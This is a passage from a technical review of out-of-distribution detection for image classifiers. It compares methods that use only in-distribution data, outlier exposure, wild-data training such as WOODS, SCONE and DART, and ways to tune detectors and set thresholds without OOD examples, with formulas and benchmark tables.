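A defender of ID-only detection can reply that a detector doesn't need a guarantee against every possible input. Catching inputs that differ greatly from the training data may be enough, and networks trained on more varied images should have features that reveal more differences. The theory supports the first part of this reply, since detection is learnable when the gap is large enough.

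The critics' own results support the second half. They compared 54 models and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally detected OOD pictures better. Larger models trained on more data also missed fewer of them. The table gives the share missed by the softmax score when it accepts 95% of ImageNet pictures:

| Network | New classes (ImageNet-OOD) | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet | 83% | 71% |
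| ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on web-scale data | 56% | 48% |

This is a substantial improvement, but the larger network still missed about half of the pictures. With other scores, it missed as few as 45% of the new classes and 33% of the textures. Even for this network, the largest tested, the linear oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%. The best standard detector did worse than the oracle, and choosing features with OOD data again closed much of the gap.

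Part of the improvement from pretraining may also come from models having already seen the test images. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some of the 54 models had trained on. Those models' AUROC rose sharply, while their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

The evidence for relying on far-OOD data is weaker than the theorem suggests, because the gap has to exist in the features the detector uses. Striped textures were almost impossible to detect from the classifiers' outputs, even though textures look nothing like most ImageNet photographs. Similarly, the small network trained only on cars and lorries gave a dog and a lorry the same label with high confidence.

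## What changes when out-of-distribution examples are available for training?

The best possible score is p_ood(x) / p_id(x), and in-distribution data can help estimate only the denominator. With OOD examples, a developer can estimate the numerator too. But that estimate reflects only the examples the developer has, and the OOD inputs the system receives in use may be different.

A developer can have four kinds of OOD examples, and each makes a different assumption about what comes later:

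| Supply | How training uses it | Assumption about later OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples of the expected OOD data | A classifier learns to separate them from ID data | It comes from the same distribution |
| A broad set of auxiliary outliers | The classifier learns to be unsure about them, or to put them in an extra class | It resembles some of the outliers |
| A few labelled anomalies | A method for ID data gains a penalty for accepting them | It differs from ID data in the same ways |
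| Unlabelled wild data | The detector flags as much of it as a limit on false alarms allows | The same kinds of OOD input keep arriving |

### A binary classifier estimates the likelihood ratio

Suppose a carmaker knows that the unfamiliar objects on its roads will be deer, and it has thousands of labelled pictures of them. It can train a binary classifier to output q(x), the probability that a picture x is OOD. If a share π of the training pictures is OOD, the usual loss is

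−(1 − π) E_id[log(1 − q(x))] − π E_ood[log q(x)],

where E_id and E_ood are averages over the ID and OOD pictures. For any given x, the best q(x) balances the two terms:

(1 − π) p_id(x) / (1 − q(x)) = π p_ood(x) / q(x).

Rearranging gives

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = [π / (1 − π)] × [p_ood(x) / p_id(x)].

The classifier's odds are therefore the likelihood ratio times a constant. With equal numbers of ID and OOD pictures, the constant is 1, so a kind of picture four times as common among the OOD examples as among the ID ones gets odds of 4, or a q of 0.8. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so the carmaker doesn't need to know how common deer will be on the road. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) connects binary classifiers to the likelihood ratio in this way.

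The result is exact only for a perfect classifier with unlimited data. It also leaves q(x) undefined for inputs that appear in neither group. A moose might get a high q because it resembles a deer, or a low q because it lacks the white tail that the classifier learned to associate with deer.

### Outlier exposure and the extra class

A developer who doesn't know what to expect can collect a broad set of auxiliary outliers instead. *Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks and other colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the ordinary classifier but trains it to give every label the same probability on the outliers. For K labels, the loss is

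E_in[−log p(y|x)] + α E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k|x′)].

The first term rewards the correct label y on an ID input x. The second term, weighted by α, is smallest when the K probabilities for an outlier x′ are equal. With two labels, car and lorry, an image of a deer adds 0.69 to the second term if the model gives each label 50%, and 1.97 if it gives "car" 98%. After training, the developer can use the softmax score as before.

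The extra class works differently. The classifier gets an additional label, "none of these", and learns to give it to the outliers:

E_in[−log p(y|x)] + α E_out[−log p(K+1|x′)].

The probability of the extra label then serves as the score.

The two losses have different ideal solutions. Let L(x) be the ratio of the outlier density to the ID density, and let p_id(k|x) be the true probability of label k for an ID input that looks like x. With unlimited data, the best outputs are

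outlier exposure: p(k|x) = [p_id(k|x) + αL(x)/K] / [1 + αL(x)]

extra class: p(K+1|x) = αL(x) / [1 + αL(x)].

The extra class's probability, like the binary classifier's output, depends only on the likelihood ratio. With outlier exposure, the softmax score also depends on uncertainty about the label. With ten labels and α = 1, an ID photograph that could equally well be labelled "car" or "lorry", and that resembles no outlier, has a highest class probability of 0.5. A picture with only one plausible label that is as common among the outliers as among the ID data has a highest class probability of 0.55, so the softmax score treats it as less suspicious than the first. The extra class would have probability 0 for the first picture and 0.5 for the second, which ranks them correctly. This supports an objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier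 trained with outlier exposure still has only ID classes to choose from.

### How similar the outliers must be

Outlier exposure works very well on small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 300,000 random photographs as outliers and tested it on six other datasets. The average AUROC of the softmax score rose from 0.93 to 0.99.

The method did much worse on larger images. Wang and colleagues tried two sets of outliers, Places and YFCC15M, and scored each input by the network's highest raw output. The table gives the AUROC for detecting new classes:

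| New classes | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easier | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, harder | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Birds, easier | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Birds, harder | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Aircraft, harder | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Training on outliers from Places slightly improved detection of new ImageNet classes, but both sets of outliers made new birds and aircraft harder to detect. This is possibly because a bird classifier can recognise most of these outliers from the absence of a bird, without learning the details that distinguish a new species from a known one.

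To explain the difference between the benchmarks, Wang and colleagues measured how close the test data were to the training outliers. For each of n OOD test pictures, they found the K nearest outliers in a network's feature space and averaged the distances:

D = (1 / nK) Σ_i Σ_k d(z_i, z_k).

Here z_i is the test picture's feature vector and z_k is the feature vector of its k-th nearest outlier. The AUROC of outlier exposure fell as D increased, on both small and large benchmarks. A second measure of distance showed the same pattern. Replacing the 300,000 random photographs with YFCC15M, a much larger collection, also failed to improve on the original results for CIFAR-10.

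This is good evidence that similarity matters more than the number of outliers. But it doesn't give developers an easy way to choose outliers, because calculating D requires the OOD test data. Wang and colleagues conclude that suitable outliers can be found for small benchmarks but are very hard to find for realistic ones.

An experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* showed the same limitation with the extra class. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these", and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

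The experiment used only two kinds of outlier, and a developer would normally include some animals. The measure of similarity was also rough, since it compared the names of the classes, not the pictures. For example, "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" in ordinary text, but the mice in CIFAR-100 are animals. The experiment still shows that an extra class doesn't automatically cover everything outside the known classes.

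### The cost to known classes

Outlier exposure can also make the classifier worse at its original task. The researchers who ran the keyboard experiment trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using a set of photographs called TIN-597 as outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of new class, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and by more than 10 percentage points on known classes under changed conditions.

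This is probably because a network trained to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of unfamiliar pictures also makes them on a car in snow. Wang and colleagues found a similar drawback using their outlier-aware accuracy, which counts both correct labels and justified flags. With the softmax score, this accuracy fell from 0.661 to 0.623 when they trained with outliers from YFCC15M.

Whether the loss of accuracy in snow is worth accepting depends on the setting. It doesn't matter if the detector has to flag only new classes and conditions never change. In the full-spectrum and model-specific settings, the loss makes the system either mislabel more cars or reject more of them.

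### A few labelled anomalies

In some applications, OOD examples exist but are rare. A factory may have thousands of pictures of good parts and ten of cracked ones. Ten examples are too few to estimate p_ood(x), but they can correct a detector that otherwise relies on ID data. One way is to train a network f so that ID inputs x_i land near a central point c and the anomalies a_j land far from it:

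Σ_i ‖f(x_i) − c‖² + λ Σ_j 1 / ‖f(a_j) − c‖².

Without the second sum, the network could minimise the loss by mapping every input to c. The terrain method had the same problem and needed a normalizing flow to prevent it. With even one anomaly in the training data, mapping every input to c makes the loss infinite.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) report in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* that training on just a few outliers can substantially improve detection. This seems to conflict with the hamster and mouse result, but a simple calculation shows how both could be true.

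The earlier detector with 100 independent features, only one of them relevant, caught about 16% of OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the developer gets ten labelled anomalies and averages each feature over them, the 99 irrelevant averages stay within about one standard deviation of their normal values, while the relevant one is about three away. This makes the relevant feature easy to identify. A detector that uses only that feature and flags unusual values in the direction of the anomalies catches 91% at the same false-alarm rate.

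But the ten anomalies make the detector worse at catching OOD inputs that differ in another feature. The improved detector doesn't use that feature, so it catches only 5% of these inputs, the same as random flagging, compared with 16% before. A few examples can therefore be enough if later OOD inputs differ from ID data in the same way as the examples. Ten varied anomalies should be more useful than a thousand pictures of one kind of object, such as cups. A cautious developer would also keep a detector that checks all the features.

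### Learning from unlabelled wild data

A deployed system receives OOD inputs whether or not anyone collects them. *Wild data* are the unlabelled inputs from deployment, which mix ID and OOD examples much as the terrain images mixed safe ground and hazards. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, model them as

p_wild(x) = (1 − π) p_id(x) + π p_ood(x),

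where π is the unknown share of OOD inputs. Dividing by p_id(x) gives (1 − π) + πL(x), where L(x) is again the likelihood ratio. This rises with L(x), so ranking inputs by how much more common they are in the wild data than in the ID data gives the best possible order, even though nobody has labelled a single OOD example.

Their method, WOODS, uses this without estimating the densities. It solves a problem with one goal and two limits:

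- **Goal:** accept as few wild inputs as possible.
- **First limit:** the false-alarm rate on known ID data must not exceed α.
- **Second limit:** the classifier's error on labelled ID data must not exceed τ.

This works because, as long as the false-alarm rate stays fixed, accepting fewer wild pictures means missing fewer OOD ones. If 100 of 1,000 wild pictures are OOD, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate accepts 855 of the 900 ID pictures. If it accepts 900 pictures in total, it has missed 45 OOD pictures. If it accepts 870, it has missed only 15. Without the limit on false alarms, the detector could flag everything. The second limit prevents the network from improving detection by giving up accuracy.

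WOODS starts from a trained classifier and flags inputs whose energy is above 0. Because a count of accepted inputs changes in jumps, the method replaces it with a smooth function that training can optimize. It penalizes the network when it exceeds a limit and increases the penalty if the violation continues. In the experiments, the first limit, α, was 5%, and the second was twice the classifier's original loss.

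Rare OOD inputs are harder to learn from. If only 10 of the 1,000 wild pictures are OOD, the number of accepted ID pictures varies by about 7 from sample to sample, which can hide most of the difference between a good detector and a bad one. For two classes, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound on the gap from the best possible result. The bound grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the fraction of wild inputs that are OOD.

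They tested WOODS with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Half of the training pictures were labelled, and the other half went into the wild data. In the first test, 10% of the wild data came from the same OOD dataset that they later used for testing. The table gives averages over five such datasets:

| Method | Training data | FPR95 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | ID only | 80% | 76% |
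| Mahalanobis distance | ID only | 60% | 76% |
| Outlier exposure | ID and wild | 19% | 72% |
| WOODS | ID and wild | 12% | 75% |

WOODS missed about a fifth as many OOD pictures as the best detector trained only on ID data, and lost only about one point of accuracy. Outlier exposure lost more accuracy, probably because it treated all the wild pictures as outliers, including the 90% that were ID.

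In the second test, the OOD part of the wild data consisted of random photographs, but the test still used the other five datasets. Averaging the reported FPR95 values over those datasets gives:

| Share of wild data that is OOD | Outlier exposure | WOODS |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 59% |
| 10% | 74% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 48% |
| 100% | 45% | 47% |

With 10% OOD data, the miss rate of WOODS rose from 12% to 54%, only slightly better than the 60% for the Mahalanobis distance, which used no wild data. Most of the advantage in the first test therefore came from training on the right kind of OOD data. But outlier exposure trained on a pure set of random photographs had a miss rate of 45%, far below the softmax score's 80%. So broad outliers can help detect OOD data that they don't match, though much less than matching outliers do.

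Wild data remove the need for OOD labels in training, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues still used known OOD pictures for validation. A developer without such pictures might do somewhat worse than either table suggests.

### When the wild data include a car in snow

Real wild data also contain known classes under changed conditions. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, therefore divide the mixture into three parts:

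p_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) p_id + π_c p_covariate + π_s p_semantic.

Cars in snow belong to the second part and deer to the third. Both kinds of picture are more common in the wild data than in the training data, so WOODS trains the network to flag both. Flagging a picture means raising its energy, which requires low raw outputs for every label. For a car in snow, this includes the correct label, so the network becomes worse at recognising such cars.

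In an experiment with CIFAR-10, training on wild data from deployment made two classifiers much worse at labelling the noisy pictures that were common in that data. Half of the wild pictures were CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, 10% were house numbers, and the rest were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. An ordinary classifier labelled 75% of noisy test pictures correctly, compared with 53% for one trained with WOODS and 38% for one trained with outlier exposure on the same wild data.

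SCONE, a method by Bai and colleagues, differs from WOODS only in keeping the energy of ID inputs below a negative margin η, such as −10, rather than below 0. Noisy pictures near these inputs should then also have low energy and a high output for the correct label.

For two classes, Bai and colleagues prove how large the margin needs to be. They assume that every changed picture has features within a distance δ of an ID picture with the same label, and that the difference between the two raw outputs changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If all ID pictures meet the limits, every changed picture gets the correct label and passes the detector as long as

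η < −log 2 − Lδ/2.

If L is 1 and δ is 4, the margin must be below −2.69. The further the changed pictures are from the ID data, the stronger the margin has to be. But the detector may then also accept deer that lie close to the known classes, and the results for different margins show this trade-off:

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy known classes | House numbers missed (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as WOODS) | 53% | 2% |
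| −2 | 58% | 3% |
| −10 | 85% | 11% |
| −20 | 85% | 19% |

A margin of −10 raised accuracy by 32 points but increased the share of missed house numbers from 2% to 11%. On 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 44% to 65% but missed 27% of plant photographs, up from 10.5%.

SCONE is better understood as a way to make a classifier robust while keeping reasonable detection. On one set of cropped scene photographs, it missed 10% of OOD pictures, while the energy score of an ordinary classifier trained without wild data missed 8%. These FPR95 values come from thresholds that accept 95% of clean ID pictures, so they don't measure how many noisy ID pictures the detector would flag. The wild data and the test data also both contained Gaussian noise, which makes the gain in accuracy easier to achieve than it would be with an unexpected change in the weather.

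### Adapting while the system runs

WOODS and SCONE collect wild data first and then retrain the network. A newer approach keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the detector as inputs arrive. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* that this suits changing conditions, because a change such as snow affects familiar and unfamiliar objects at the same time. A fixed description of ID features soon becomes outdated, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar objects may remain visible.

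Their method, DART, keeps two average feature vectors, or *prototypes*, one for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs. It needs no labels and no access to the training data:

1. For the first batch, it calculates the softmax score of each input and uses a standard rule, Otsu's method, to split the scores into two well-separated groups. The average features of each group become the first prototypes.
2. For each input in the next batch, it measures the distance d_I to the ID prototype and d_O to the OOD prototype. With the sign chosen so that higher means more suspicious, the score is d_I / (d_I + d_O). An input at distances of 6 and 2 scores 0.75.
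3. It splits these scores with Otsu's method again, drops inputs that lie unusually far from their prototype, and averages the features of each group.
4. It moves the old prototypes part of the way towards the new averages, so that one bad batch can't change them completely.

DART does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise damage different layers. The first split may also get the groups the wrong way round, and each update would then reinforce the mistake. DART therefore occasionally compares its prototypes with the softmax score and swaps them if they appear reversed.

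Lee and colleagues applied 15 kinds of severe distortion to both ID and OOD pictures, so detectors couldn't tell them apart by the distortion alone. With ImageNet as the ID data, the AUROC of detectors that rely on stored training statistics fell to around 0.5. DART's AUROC was at least 9 percentage points higher than that of any earlier method compared, and its FPR95 was 40 points lower. On undistorted pictures, its AUROC was 5 points higher and its FPR95 was 19 points lower.

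The main tests favoured DART because half of every batch was OOD. Otsu's method always produces two groups, so if a batch contains only cars, it will still put some of them in the OOD group, and their features will pull the OOD prototype towards ordinary cars. This could happen often on a real road, where most batches may contain nothing unfamiliar. A single OOD prototype also works best when the unfamiliar inputs resemble one another, as house numbers do, but a deer, a sofa and a fallen tree can all appear on the same road. Lee and colleagues correctly argue that the surroundings limit what can appear, so a car may encounter a new type of vehicle but not a satellite image.

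Lee and colleagues describe two earlier methods that also adapt to the test data. RTL fits a new rule to each batch, using a relation between the features and an existing OOD score. OODD keeps a growing dictionary of suspicious features but doesn't update its description of the ID data, which could be a weakness when the weather changes.

### Compared with the in-distribution-only setting

| | In-distribution data only | OOD examples also available |
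|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | A fair sample of ID data | ID data, plus labelled outliers or unlabelled inputs from deployment |
| **What the detector learns** | What ID data look like, p_id(x), or which known label fits best | How ID data differ from the available OOD data, ideally p_ood(x) / p_id(x) |
| **Typical failure** | It misses OOD inputs that look normal by the chosen score, or flags harmless changes | It misses OOD inputs unlike the training outliers, or becomes worse at recognising known classes under changed conditions |

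## How can a detector be tuned and tested without out-of-distribution examples?

Even a detector trained only on in-distribution data usually has settings that somebody must choose. *ReAct*, for example, limits every feature in the network's last hidden layer to a maximum value τ, because OOD inputs often produce a few unusually large features. Suppose an in-distribution picture of a car has the features (2, 3, 1), an OOD picture of a deer has (0, 9, 0), and the classifier's top output is the sum of the features. Without a limit, the deer's output is 9 and the car's is 6, so the deer looks more familiar. Setting τ to 4 lowers the deer's output to 4, below the car's, but setting it to 8 lowers the deer's output only to 8. Both limits leave the car's features unchanged, so we can't choose between them using the car alone.

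### OOD data hidden in the tuning

The easiest way to choose τ is to try several values on OOD pictures and keep the best. Zhang and colleagues report that several early detectors, including ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, were tuned on the same samples later used to test them. They also list *Generalized ODIN*, but the paper that introduced it describes tuning on ID data alone.

To avoid such overoptimistic results, OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate OOD pictures for tuning:

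| ID data | OOD pictures for tuning | Use of other pictures from the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 1,000 from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | Near-OOD test |
| ImageNet or a 200-class subset | 1,763 from OpenImage-O, a varied photograph collection | Far-OOD test |

The software tries a list of settings for each detector and keeps those with the highest AUROC on these pictures and some held-out ID pictures. For methods that train a network, the same pictures also help select the best saved version of the network.

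Under this protocol, ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.829 for near-OOD data and 0.880 for far-OOD data. The softmax score, which has nothing to tune, reached 0.880 and 0.907. ODIN did much better than the softmax score in its original experiments. Those experiments used other networks and test sets, so the tuning may not explain the whole change.

Zhang and colleagues used different classes for tuning and testing, but the tuning images and one of the test sets both come from Tiny ImageNet. A detector tuned this way may therefore do better on that test set than on one from an unrelated source.

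Recent papers still follow OpenOOD's protocol, including some that stress how little data their methods need. Krumpl and colleagues followed it when comparing detectors that they recommend for needing no OOD data. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, emphasise that their detector requires no training data. Computing its score takes only the trained classifier and the new input, but the score has two settings: a percentile p that decides which features count as large, and the strength λ of a penalty for features that lower the predicted label's output. Kim and colleagues tried 80 combinations of these settings on OpenOOD's validation images, which include OOD examples, and kept the best one for each network.

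The best values varied widely between networks. The best λ was 3 for one standard ImageNet network and 12, the highest value tried, for a vision transformer. On two other networks, the AUROC rose with λ at first and then fell. A developer with a new network therefore can't rely on the published settings. The comparison between detectors is still reasonable, since Kim and colleagues tuned the others on the same pictures, but a detector that uses "no training data" can still use OOD data for tuning.

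### Holding out known classes

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, propose a way to choose settings from the classifier's own training data. They treat some of the known classes as if they were unknown. For CIFAR-10, the method works as follows:

1. Choose M of the ten classes at random, such as cats and ships, to serve as simulated OOD data.
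2. Train a new copy of the classifier on the remaining classes. The original won't do, because it has already learned to recognise cats and ships.
3. Draw equal numbers of pictures from the held-out and remaining classes, and measure how well the detector separates them with a given choice of settings.
4. Repeat this with other random classes and other samples of pictures, and average the results.
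5. Search for the settings with the best average.
6. Do all of this for several values of M, check each winner on newly drawn samples, and keep the settings with the best result.
7. Apply those settings to the original classifier, which knows all ten classes.

If φ stands for the settings, N for the number of random class choices and S for the number of samples drawn for each, then step 5 looks for the φ that maximises

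(1/N) Σ_i (1/S) Σ_j AUROC(φ; class choice i, sample j).

The averaging matters because the best settings for one held-out class may be poor for another. Suppose a developer compares two settings on three splits:

| Held-out class | AUROC with τ = 4 | AUROC with τ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Lorry | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Ship | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.82 |

A developer who held out only lorries would choose 8, but the average slightly favours 4.

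A small M gives the simulated OOD data little variety, but a large M makes the retrained classifier too different from the one that the developer will use. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried every M from 1 to 5 with ten random choices each, for a total of 50 splits. They report that each experiment took about 30 minutes on a workstation. If that means one retraining, all 50 would take about 25 hours. They tested only convolutional networks, and they warn that the amount of computation could be a problem for transformers, large language models and networks that label every pixel.

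The rule for choosing M can mislead, because a high AUROC in step 6 may mean that the settings are good or only that the held-out classes were easy to separate. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, the rule chose M = 10 for PLF, the most complex detector in the study. This gave an average AUROC of 0.871 on real OOD data, the lowest of the four options, whereas holding out 30 classes would have given 0.880. The loss is small, though, and M generally made little difference in the study.

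The method also assumes that settings chosen on the retrained classifiers will suit the original, so a developer should train them in exactly the same way as the original. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training procedures, and found that the procedure strongly affected which detectors worked well.

### Noise and perturbed pictures

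There are cheaper ways to make a validation set, and Mondal and colleagues compare two of them with held-out classes. Neither requires retraining.

The first uses pictures of pure noise. Each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 128, the middle of the range from 0 to 255. The second slightly alters ID pictures to make the classifier do worse:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)),

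where L is the classifier's loss for the correct label y. ODIN uses a similar formula, but it alters a picture to raise the classifier's confidence, whereas this change makes the correct label less likely.

Noise and perturbed images are both odd stand-ins for an unseen class such as deer. Almost any detector setting may separate noise from photographs, so noise may not help to choose between settings. A perturbed car is still a car, and the change can be too small for a person to see. Tuning a detector to flag the perturbed car favors sensitivity to a kind of covariate shift, which is the wrong aim in full-spectrum detection.

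Mondal and colleagues chose the noise level and the size of ε by the same resampling method as M. Besides PLF, which has seven settings, they tuned four other detectors. VRA has three settings, while ReAct, ASH and KNN have one each. PLF, VRA, ReAct and ASH all reshape the network's features before computing a score, and KNN measures the distance to the k-th nearest training picture. Averaging some of their AUROC results over the OOD test sets gives:

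| Detector and ID data | Tuned on noise | Tuned on perturbed pictures | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLF, CIFAR-10 | 0.860 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| PLF, CIFAR-100 | 0.676 | 0.801 | 0.809 |
| PLF, ImageNet | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| VRA, CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.890 | 0.898 |
| ASH, CIFAR-10 | 0.779 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| KNN, ImageNet | 0.714 | 0.826 | 0.826 |

The ImageNet rows are for ResNet-50, a widely used network. Tuning on held-out classes gave the best results for detectors with several settings, probably because having more settings makes it easier to overfit to noise or perturbations. For detectors with one setting, tuning on perturbed pictures often did as well or better and took much less computation. Tuning on noise was the riskiest choice because it sometimes failed badly even for detectors with one setting.

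Tuning on held-out classes gave the best PLF result for ResNet-50 on only three of the five OOD test sets in the paper's own figures, although its text claims all five. Tuning on noise did clearly better on close-ups of textures, 0.954 against 0.903, and very slightly better on OpenImage-O.

### Compared with tuning on real OOD data

Mondal and colleagues also compare held-out classes with OpenOOD's tuning pictures. These are the AUROCs for PLF:

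| ID data | Near-OOD, tuned on real OOD data | Near-OOD, tuned on held-out classes | Far-OOD, tuned on real OOD data | Far-OOD, tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.897 | 0.868 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.804 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.932 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.953 | 0.919 |

They describe the two approaches as generally comparable. That is fair for CIFAR-100 but overstates the similarity for CIFAR-10, where the share of near-OOD pairs that PLF puts in the wrong order rises from 10.3% to 13.3%. With held-out classes, PLF also did no better on CIFAR-10 than the softmax score, which needs no tuning and reached 0.880 and 0.907. Tuning was worthwhile on the full ImageNet test, where the softmax score reached only 0.760 and 0.852.

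On the two ImageNet benchmarks, all five detectors did worse on far-OOD data when tuned on held-out classes than when tuned on real OOD data. On near-OOD data, they did slightly better in eight of the ten comparisons. One possible explanation is that a held-out class of photographs resembles near-OOD data more than far-OOD data. Another is that OpenOOD's tuning images for ImageNet come from one of the three far-OOD test collections, which may give real OOD tuning an unfair advantage in the far-OOD tests. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

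Tuning on real OOD data doesn't guarantee good settings either. When Mondal and colleagues tuned the same detectors on several OOD collections, the miss rates varied enough to change which detector performed best. A developer who tunes on deer may get a worse detector of fallen trees than a developer who tunes on held-out classes.

Choosing a detector is also a form of tuning. KNN tuned on held-out classes reached 0.905 and 0.928 on CIFAR-10, better than PLF even when PLF was tuned on real OOD data. But on ImageNet's near-OOD data, KNN reached only 0.715, below the softmax score. A developer who chooses KNN because of its CIFAR-10 test results has used OOD data to choose the detector. Held-out classes could in principle help developers choose between detectors, though Mondal and colleagues used them only to tune each detector separately.

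### What held-out classes can't imitate

Held-out classes imitate a near semantic shift. The held-out pictures come from the same collection as the others, with much the same cameras, lighting and style, so they differ mainly in what they show. A detector therefore can't do well by recognising the collection instead of the object. But for the same reason, the method doesn't test covariate shift. Two choices of τ could be equally good at flagging a held-out class while one of them also flags every car in snow, and the developer would have no reason to prefer the one that doesn't. OpenOOD has the same gap, because its full-spectrum benchmarks add changed conditions to the test data but not to the tuning data.

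A developer whose ID data cover several conditions can partly fill this gap by holding out a condition as well. For example, if some training pictures were taken at night, the developer can train a copy of the classifier without them and then test the detector on them. In the full-spectrum setting, a well-tuned detector would accept the night-time cars and still flag the held-out classes. In the model-specific setting, of the night-time cars, it would flag only those that the copy mislabels. This tests the detector's response to darkness but not to fog or a new camera.

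The method also needs enough classes to hold some out. A dialogue system with 150 intents can spare 15 of them, but a classifier that knows only cars and lorries would have nothing to distinguish if it lost one. Choosing classes at random often leaves similar ones in the training data, such as dogs when cats are held out. Holding out a whole group, such as all the animals or all the banking requests, would give a somewhat larger shift.

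Pretrained backbones cause a harder problem, because leaving deer out of the final training stage doesn't make them unfamiliar to a network already trained on web pictures of them. Settings that work for deer may then not work for an object that was absent from all the training data.

### Synthetic examples for one setting

Liang and colleagues tune LogitGap with much less computation. LogitGap measures the gap between a classifier's highest raw output and the average of the next highest ones. Its only setting is N, the number of outputs to include. With many classes, the lowest outputs are similar for ID and OOD inputs, so including them mostly adds noise.

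To choose N, they make synthetic OOD examples by blending the features of ID examples and adding random noise. They then take the N that gives the largest difference in average score between the ID and synthetic examples. The highest output doesn't depend on N, so this is the same as maximising

average of outputs 2 to N for synthetic OOD data − average of outputs 2 to N for ID data.

Suppose the sorted outputs are typically (9, 4, 2, 1, 1) for ID examples and (6, 5, 4, 1, 1) for synthetic ones:

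| N | ID average | Synthetic average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

The best choice of N is 3. The rule uses only averages, so it could select an N for which the averages are far apart but the individual scores overlap heavily.

The synthetic examples are also likely to suit LogitGap. A blend of a car and a lorry tends to give both labels similar outputs, which is the pattern LogitGap detects, but it doesn't resemble a moose that gets the same outputs as a car. A poor simulation has fewer ways to distort the detector when the developer has only one number to choose, so this is less of a concern than it would be with PLF, which has seven.

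### Setting the threshold

After fixing the settings, the developer chooses a threshold, usually one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. This threshold depends on which ID inputs the developer sets aside to calculate it, and a random split is often misleading.

Suppose an exoskeleton's detector stores strides from five people and scores a new stride by its distance to the nearest stored one. If the strides are split at random, each person's strides appear in both the stored and held-out sets, so a held-out stride usually lies close to a stored stride from the same person. A new wearer has no stored strides, so even their ordinary strides may lie much farther from the nearest stored one.

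The remedy is to leave out one whole person at a time, build the detector from the other four, and measure the false alarms on the person left out. The results might look like this:

| Set-aside strides | False alarms, threshold 1.5 | False alarms, threshold 3 | False alarms, threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from all five people | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| All of Anna's | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| All of Ben's | 35% | 6% | 2% |
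| All of Chloe's | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| All of David's | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| All of Ella's | 30% | 3% | 1% |
| Average of the five people | 33% | 7% | 2% |

Tuning on the random split gives a threshold of 1.5, which would flag about a third of a new wearer's ordinary strides. A threshold of 3 brings the average down to 7%, but David would still lose help on a fifth of his strides. Only a threshold of 4 keeps everyone at 5% or below. The developer has to decide whether the limit applies to the average wearer or to each one.

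For this purpose, the sample size is the number of people, not the number of strides. If the next wearer is like a random draw from the same population, they have about a one in six chance of having more false alarms than any of the five. Recording another thousand strides from Anna doesn't change that. The conformal guarantee on false alarms has the same limitation.

The right group to leave out depends on what will change in use. A robot's camera may record several nearly identical frames each second, so a random split of one drive puts near-copies on both sides. Its developer should leave out whole drives, preferably from other days and places. For a medical system that will move between hospitals, the developer should leave out whole hospitals. If all the data come from one site, no split can show how much sites differ. The developer then needs data from a second site, but these are ordinary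 ID data and usually safe to collect.

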